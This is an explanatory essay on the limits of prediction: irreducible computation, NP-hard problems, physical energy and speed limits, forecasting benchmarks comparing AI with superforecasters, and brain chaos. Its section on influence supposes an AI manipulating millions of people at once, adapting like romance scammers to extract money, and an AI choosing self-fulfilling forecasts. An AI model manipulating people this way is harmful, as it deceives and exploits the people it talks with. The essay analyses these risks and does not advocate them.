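Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours in the row above was black. If the first row has a single black cell, a formula gives the colour of any cell a million rows down by comparing two numbers of about 20 binary digits each, so you don't need to compute the rows in between.

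Rule 30 is only slightly more complicated. A cell turns black if exactly one of these statements about the row above is true:

- Its left neighbour was black.
- The cell itself, its right neighbour or both were black.

The column below the starting cell looks random, and Wolfram suspects that there is no shortcut for computing it. In 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether finding the column's nth cell always takes at least about n steps.

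An irreducible process has no shortcut, but you can still predict it by simulating it faster than it runs. Calculating the millionth cell of the column directly takes about half a trillion updates, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. If a program already runs on the fastest computer available, you can only predict its result this way by starting earlier.

It is also hard to know that a process has no shortcut. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a program with six internal states that stops after more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps, which is more than any computer could ever run. People know its running time only because they found a pattern that let them skip nearly all of the steps. A more intelligent predictor might find shortcuts in other processes that people think have none.

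*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* claims that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and irreducible ways. Even if that is true, some of the system's behavior could still be predictable. For example, a modern spreadsheet program can carry out any computation if it has enough memory, so there are some questions that no general method can answer for every spreadsheet, but you can still be confident that the program will add up a column of expenses correctly.

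### Do hard problems cap intelligence?

Many problems have a method that always works but takes far too long. Suppose a salesperson wants the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. Checking every possible route would find it. Ten cities have 181,440 possible routes, but 60 cities have nearly 10⁸⁰, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe.

Finding the shortest route is NP-hard, which means that a quick way of solving it would provide a quick way of solving every problem in NP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, as a completed sudoku is. "Quick" here means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that there is no quick way of solving NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

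Extra computing power helps much less with some problems than with others. In this table, a computer can just manage a problem of size 50 in the time available:

| Steps for a problem of size n | Largest problem with 1,000 times the computing power |
|---|---|
| n | 50,000 |
| n² | About 1,600 |
| n³ | 500 |
| 2ⁿ | 60 |

If most important problems are like those in the bottom row, a vastly more powerful AI might accomplish only slightly more than people do. Naam made a version of this argument in an earlier essay on the singularity. If designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of effort, an AI of intelligence 2, twice that of its designers, could design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.4, which is only 70% as intelligent as the AI. Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, argued that computationally hard problems would always leave work for people.

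The essayist Gwern Branwen replies to both in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Against Naam, Branwen argues that an AI can copy itself, so it can always produce a mind 100% as intelligent as itself. Naam's calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, although an AI could use more chips or take more time. The rest of Naam's argument is that improvements get harder to find. The growth model of AI research already includes that difficulty, which doesn't settle whether progress speeds up or slows down. In reply to Myhrvold, Branwen gives chess and Go as examples of AI's successes. Both games are extremely hard in this technical sense when the board can be any size.

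Gwern's main objection is that NP-hardness concerns exact answers to the worst cases. Delivery companies don't need the very shortest route, and nobody chooses their customers' addresses to make the problem difficult. Programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, a program had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

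Even a small improvement can be worth a lot. Suppose a delivery company spends half its revenue on transport and keeps 4% as profit. If better planning cuts its transport costs by 2%, its profit rises by a quarter. Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, as long as their imperfect methods were better than ours.

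Approximation doesn't always work. An encryption key with one wrong digit won't decrypt a message, and cryptographers choose problems that are hard in typical cases, not just the worst ones. Some problems are hard even to approximate. Suppose you want to find the largest group of people on a social network who all know one another. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no fast method can guarantee finding a group even a hundredth as large. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Complexity no bar to AI* argues that complexity is a decent guide to difficulty, especially when it measures how hard the average case is to approximate.

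Complexity theory gives good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could break every code or perfectly optimise an entire economy. But it gives much less reason to think people could keep up with one, because human brains face the same hard problems with less computing power.

### The energy cost of computation

Physics limits computation however clever the program is. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

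E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 K, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that information can't vanish, so if it leaves the computer's memory, it has to go somewhere else, such as into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

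A gigawatt is a billion joules a second, so at Landauer's limit it can power about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bit erasures a second. The table shows how long a computer working at that rate would take to search through different numbers of cases if it erased one bit per case. The last column shows the time for the largest data centre in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which has the computing power of 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips, assuming one arithmetic operation per case.

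| Number of cases | A gigawatt at Landauer's limit | The largest data centre today |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 4 seconds | 27 years |
| 2¹²⁸ | 31 years | 7 billion years |
| 2²⁰⁰ | 10²³ years | 3 × 10³¹ years |

Even the perfect computer would need around ten trillion times the age of the universe (about 14 billion years) to check 2²⁰⁰ cases. If it used the Sun's entire output, it would still need nearly 400,000 years. The number of possible routes in the world tour is far larger, with about 11 million digits compared with 61 for 2²⁰⁰. Ordinary computers found an excellent route anyway because they didn't have to check every route.

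Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation without losing any. Such a reversible computer could in principle use far less energy, though correcting its errors would still produce heat. A quantum computer could also find one correct case among 2²⁰⁰ in roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps. These steps have to happen one after another, so at 10¹⁵ steps a second the search would take about 40 million years. Splitting the search among a hundred machines would make it only ten times as fast.

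### Bremermann's limit, Lloyd's limit and the speed of light

Quantum mechanics also limits how quickly a computer can change from one state to another. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann used this to estimate that a kilogram of matter could process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Later physicists criticised how Bremermann had interpreted the uncertainty principle. Lloyd's calculation uses a newer theorem:

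operations per second ≤ 2E / (πħ)

E is the computer's energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer became usable energy, the computer could perform up to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Lloyd compares the inside of such a computer to a thermonuclear explosion. Removing its errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun emits. A kilogram of ordinary matter might perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, while an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second.

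The speed of light limits how tightly the parts of a computer can work together. Light travels only 16 cm during one cycle of an H100's clock, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). A signal therefore takes at least 6,000 cycles to cross a one-kilometre data centre, so a very large AI has to do much of its thinking in separate parts. This delay is hardly a handicap against people, since light could circle the Earth in 0.13 seconds, before most people could react to a flash.

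### How close is present hardware?

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that an 8-bit arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, so a chip at Landauer's limit could do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. That is about three million times the 10¹³ it gives for current chips. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that chip efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, chips would take 44 years to reach the limit.

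The technology in today's chips would reach its limit sooner. Ho and colleagues estimate that it could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as it was in 2023, though their figure is uncertain by at least a factor of ten. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, that would take about 16 years. Most of the energy goes into moving data along wires rather than into the minimum needed to erase bits, so getting closer to Landauer's limit would probably require a different kind of chip.

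These limits could affect how long a speed-up driven by better chips would last, but they don't determine whether AI progress will speed up in the next few years. A 200-fold improvement is only seven or eight doublings, which AI might get through much faster than people would. Further gains from better chips would then have to wait for factories that could make the new kind of chip. Meanwhile, developers could improve their software or build more of the old chips.

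## How well people and societies can be predicted

Many consequences of AI will depend on what people do, such as whether voters accept a new law or nurses trust a new machine. A system that could foresee these reactions would have a large advantage in business and politics. But they are hard to foresee, because people's lives depend on many things that nobody records, and people can change what they do when they hear a forecast.

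### The Fragile Families Challenge

In *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested how well researchers could predict individual lives. They used a study that has followed over 4,000 families, mostly in large US cities, since a child's birth around the year 2000. Researchers received nearly 13,000 variables about the families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine, and tried to predict six things at age 15:

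- the child's school grades
- the child's grit, or persistence
- how much material hardship the household had, such as unpaid bills
- whether the household faced eviction
- whether the child's main carer lost a job
- whether the main carer took part in job training

The organisers released the answers for half of the families and kept the rest for testing. In all, 160 teams submitted predictions, many of them using machine learning. The organisers scored each set with this formula:

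R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average for every family)

An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and an R² of 0 means they are no better than guessing the average. The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even 0.2 is a small improvement. If guessing the average typically misses a child's grade-point average by 0.70, predictions with an R² of 0.2 typically miss by 0.63.

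The best entries predicted only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born, and the fourth was a related measurement from when the child was nine. The teams also tended to be wrong about the same families, whatever methods they used, so a better algorithm probably wouldn't have helped much with the same data.

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024). They attribute some of the error to imperfect learning, because a few thousand families are too few to reveal every pattern among thousands of variables. The rest would remain even with data on unlimited families, because the variables leave out things that matter. A survey at age nine can't record a death in the family when the child is 12, and it may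 not cover a neighbour who helps with homework.

Data on more families would reduce the first kind of error, and richer data, such as years of private messages, might reduce the second. The challenge shows that accuracy is tightly limited when predicting six years ahead from one survey, but a system with better data might do better. Predicting totals is much easier than predicting individuals. A city can often estimate how many families will face eviction next year without knowing which ones.

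### Forecasting world events

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political and economic predictions, and found that the experts were barely better than chance. He later identified a small group of people, called superforecasters, who did consistently better. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters.

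ForecastBench starts from the Brier score, which is (p − x)² for each question. Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance has a Brier score of 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes are expensive. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, ForecastBench converts the average into an index:

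Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(average Brier score))

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives these scores:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Certain and right every time | 100 |
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 |
| Ordinary person | 62.8 |
| Language models without special tuning | Just over 61 |
| Always answers 50% | 50 |

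The specialised systems add software around a language model. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had earlier extrapolated this would happen in November, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

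Forecasting tests that use past events can easily leak the answers. The result may be in the model's training data, or the model's search tool may find an article updated after the event. ForecastBench avoids this by asking only about events whose outcomes aren't yet known. Epoch AI points out that this keeps the answers out of the training data.

An AI system can still copy other people's forecasts. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from forecasting platforms, including prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price reflects the probability they give. ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that forecasts from the model GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

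*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculated how much forecasters add to these prices. Submitting the price unchanged would score about 70.9 on market questions. ForecastBench's own language models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so copying it exactly would have scored higher. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. Cassi AI's best system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, but with so many entries, one or two could do this well by luck. Dominus still takes these two results seriously because others had singled out both forecasters before the analysis.

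Another weakness of the comparison with people is that the superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different ones since. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but it reasonably objects that they are more accurate when they work in teams and update their forecasts, as they normally do.

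Metaculus, a forecasting website, makes a fairer comparison by giving people and AI the same questions at the same time. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters had three days for each question in early 2026 and could discuss it with each other. The AI systems, or bots, answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten best bots, which it chose using other questions. For an event that happens, the bot team's score is:

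100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

The last column of this table converts the average score into a probability. It assumes the bots gave 50% to an event that happened, and shows the probability the professionals would have given it.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Professionals' equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 56% |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
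| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 60% |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | 61% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 50.6% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 50.1% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The professionals had won clearly in mid-2025, yet only a few months later *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claimed a tie with superforecasters on ForecastBench, so a tie on one test doesn't guarantee a tie on another. By late 2026, though, results on both tests suggest the contest is very close.

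Someone who wants to change the future also needs to know what would happen if they acted. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Even a correct answer may not reveal a cause. A recession might help the opposition win and then continue after the election, but that wouldn't mean the opposition had caused it. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this with the strategy game *Freeciv*. Researchers can't replay a real election, but they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

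### Chaos in the brain

Better data and better models might not be enough to predict a person exactly, because brains can be chaotic. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence at several scales. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can fire either regularly or chaotically. The last column of this table shows how long an error takes to double 20 times, which makes it about a million times larger.

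| System | Time for an error to double | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Connected neurons in guinea pigs | 5 to 10 milliseconds | 0.1 to 0.2 seconds |
| Human brain during an epileptic seizure | 0.3 to 0.5 seconds | 6 to 10 seconds |

Brains can also switch between chaos and order. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that processes smells is normally chaotic, but it becomes regular when the rabbit smells something it has learned to recognise. The evidence is less clear for a healthy human brain as a whole. Electrodes on the scalp pick up signals from millions of neurons at once, and researchers disagree about whether the irregularity in those signals is chaos or noise.

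AI Impacts concludes that even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second, at least in its chaotic parts. Some behaviour would still be predictable. Although different neurons would soon be firing in the copy, it would speak the same language and probably order its usual coffee. The argument for unpredictability is strongest for finely balanced decisions, where a small difference in the brain could change the outcome.

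### Influence without exact prediction

Some people worry that a superintelligence could simulate a person, try thousands of messages on the simulation, and send the one that works. AI Impacts argued that this would be impossible if chaos prevents accurate simulation, and that the limit on manipulation may therefore be fairly low. It suggested checking how well people can brainwash each other, but had not done so. The Korean War is some evidence for a low limit. Chinese and North Korean captors tried to indoctrinate thousands of American prisoners, but only 21 refused to go home.

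However, a manipulator usually needs an outcome, such as a bank transfer, rather than a particular thought at a particular moment. Many different conversations can lead to that outcome. Swindlers also don't need to know in advance who will fall for a story. If one person in 10,000 does, a million messages will reach about 100 victims. People with no special ability to predict brains already do this on a large scale. Losses to romance scams reported to the US Federal Trade Commission totaled $1.14 billion in 2023.

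Romance scammers can also succeed without predicting in advance how a victim will respond. They talk to the victim for weeks, notice what works and adjust the story after each reply. An AI system could do the same with millions of people at once.

Some evidence suggests that AI can change people's minds in conversation. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had over 2,000 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the model was arguing for the truth, and the participants lost nothing by changing their minds.

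In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. They stress that it matters how much the person has to give up. They point out that in one set of tests the largest sacrifice was a £20 bonus, which went to charity, and people often give to charity anyway. Such tests don't show that AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. The scam figures show that people can manipulate each other, but not how much better AI could become at it.

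### Forecasts that people react to

Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose a bridge will have a 40-minute delay tomorrow if nobody forecasts one, and each minute of delay that a popular traffic app forecasts persuades enough drivers to avoid the bridge to cut the delay by a minute. If the app forecasts 40 minutes, there will be no delay. If it forecasts 20, the delay will be 20 minutes and the forecast will be right. More generally, a published forecast x is correct only if:

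R(x) = x

Publishing an election forecast can change how people vote. In 1954 the social scientist Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can still be correct in principle, as long as small changes in the forecast don't cause sudden jumps in the result. To make such a forecast, the forecaster has to know how voters will react to it.

Sometimes more than one forecast could come true, depending on which one people believe. If customers withdraw their money from a healthy bank only when they expect others to, a forecast of a quiet day will be correct, but a forecast of a panic could also be correct if enough people believe it. A widely trusted AI could then decide the outcome by choosing which forecast to publish. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who warns that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there.

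A person who wants to prove a forecaster wrong can behave like Contrary, the program in Turing's proof. If the forecaster says they'll order tea, they order coffee. However intelligent the forecaster is, it can't tell this person a definite forecast that they will then fulfil, but if it knows them well, it could write down the right answer and keep it secret.

Competition has a similar effect in markets. If traders discover that a share always rises on Fridays, they will buy it on Thursdays, pushing up Thursday's price until the pattern disappears. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) describes a forecasting company founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. If the money had kept growing at that rate for another seven months, it would have exceeded $100 billion. The founder didn't expect this, because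 his AI had already taken most of the easy money and rivals were competing for the rest.

### What a small edge is worth

A small edge adds up over many bets, and it adds up much faster if the trader reinvests the winnings. Suppose three traders each start with $100 and make bets that either double the stake or lose it. They follow the Kelly rule, which maximises long-run growth. For these bets, a trader with a 55% chance of winning stakes the difference between the chances of winning and losing, 55% − 45% = 10% of their money each time. If each trader wins exactly the expected share of bets, they end up with:

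| Bets won | Share of money staked each time | After 100 bets | After 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | $102 | $122 |
| 52% | 4% | $108 | $223 |
| 55% | 10% | $165 | About $15,000 |

After 1,000 bets, the trader who wins 55% of the time has 67 times as much money as the one who wins 52%. Someone who saw ten bets by each probably couldn't tell who was better.

The bets have to be on separate events. If all 1,000 depend on whether interest rates rise, they amount to one large bet. Someone also has to keep accepting the bets, which is why the AI on Kalshi couldn't continue to grow at the same rate.

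*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) argues that enormous increases in knowledge bring only modest gains in foresight, but accepts that modest gains can matter. A computer that can predict share prices five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading. A chess player who finds a better move than the opponent 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games. The paper predicts that people with good tools will be able to compete with such machines. This is more plausible in work where people have time to use the tools than in trading, where five seconds is a long time.

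An AI that is no more accurate than people can also gain an advantage by making more forecasts. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so few companies would do it for an ordinary decision. With AI, a company could get a forecast for every product it considers.

### Low ceilings and the gap beneath them

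A low limit on how accurate any forecaster can be doesn't show how close people are to that limit. The superforecasters' score of 68.9 out of 100 may leave little room for improvement. Suppose every event in a test has a 90% chance of going one way, and no available information reveals which events will go the other way. The best possible forecaster would say 90% each time and score only 70.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people already forecast geopolitical events, such as election results, almost as well as possible. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at this, especially teams using simple automated tools. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, lists their claims about forecasting and persuasion among the predictions that events have falsified or soon will. That goes too far on forecasting. AI matched top forecasters in the 2026 results, but Narayanan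 and Kapoor predicted only that it wouldn't do much better than trained people.

Alexander suggests waiting to see whether AI systems keep improving after they match the best human forecasters. If they stop there, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right, and if they keep improving, people can't have been near the ceiling. He expects the answer to be fairly clear by mid-2027 and decisive a year later. A plateau would be hard to interpret, because the systems rely on news articles and market prices that people produce, and they might stop improving for lack of better information. In that case, a company with its own data on what millions of people buy, read and say might be able to predict better than any public test would show.
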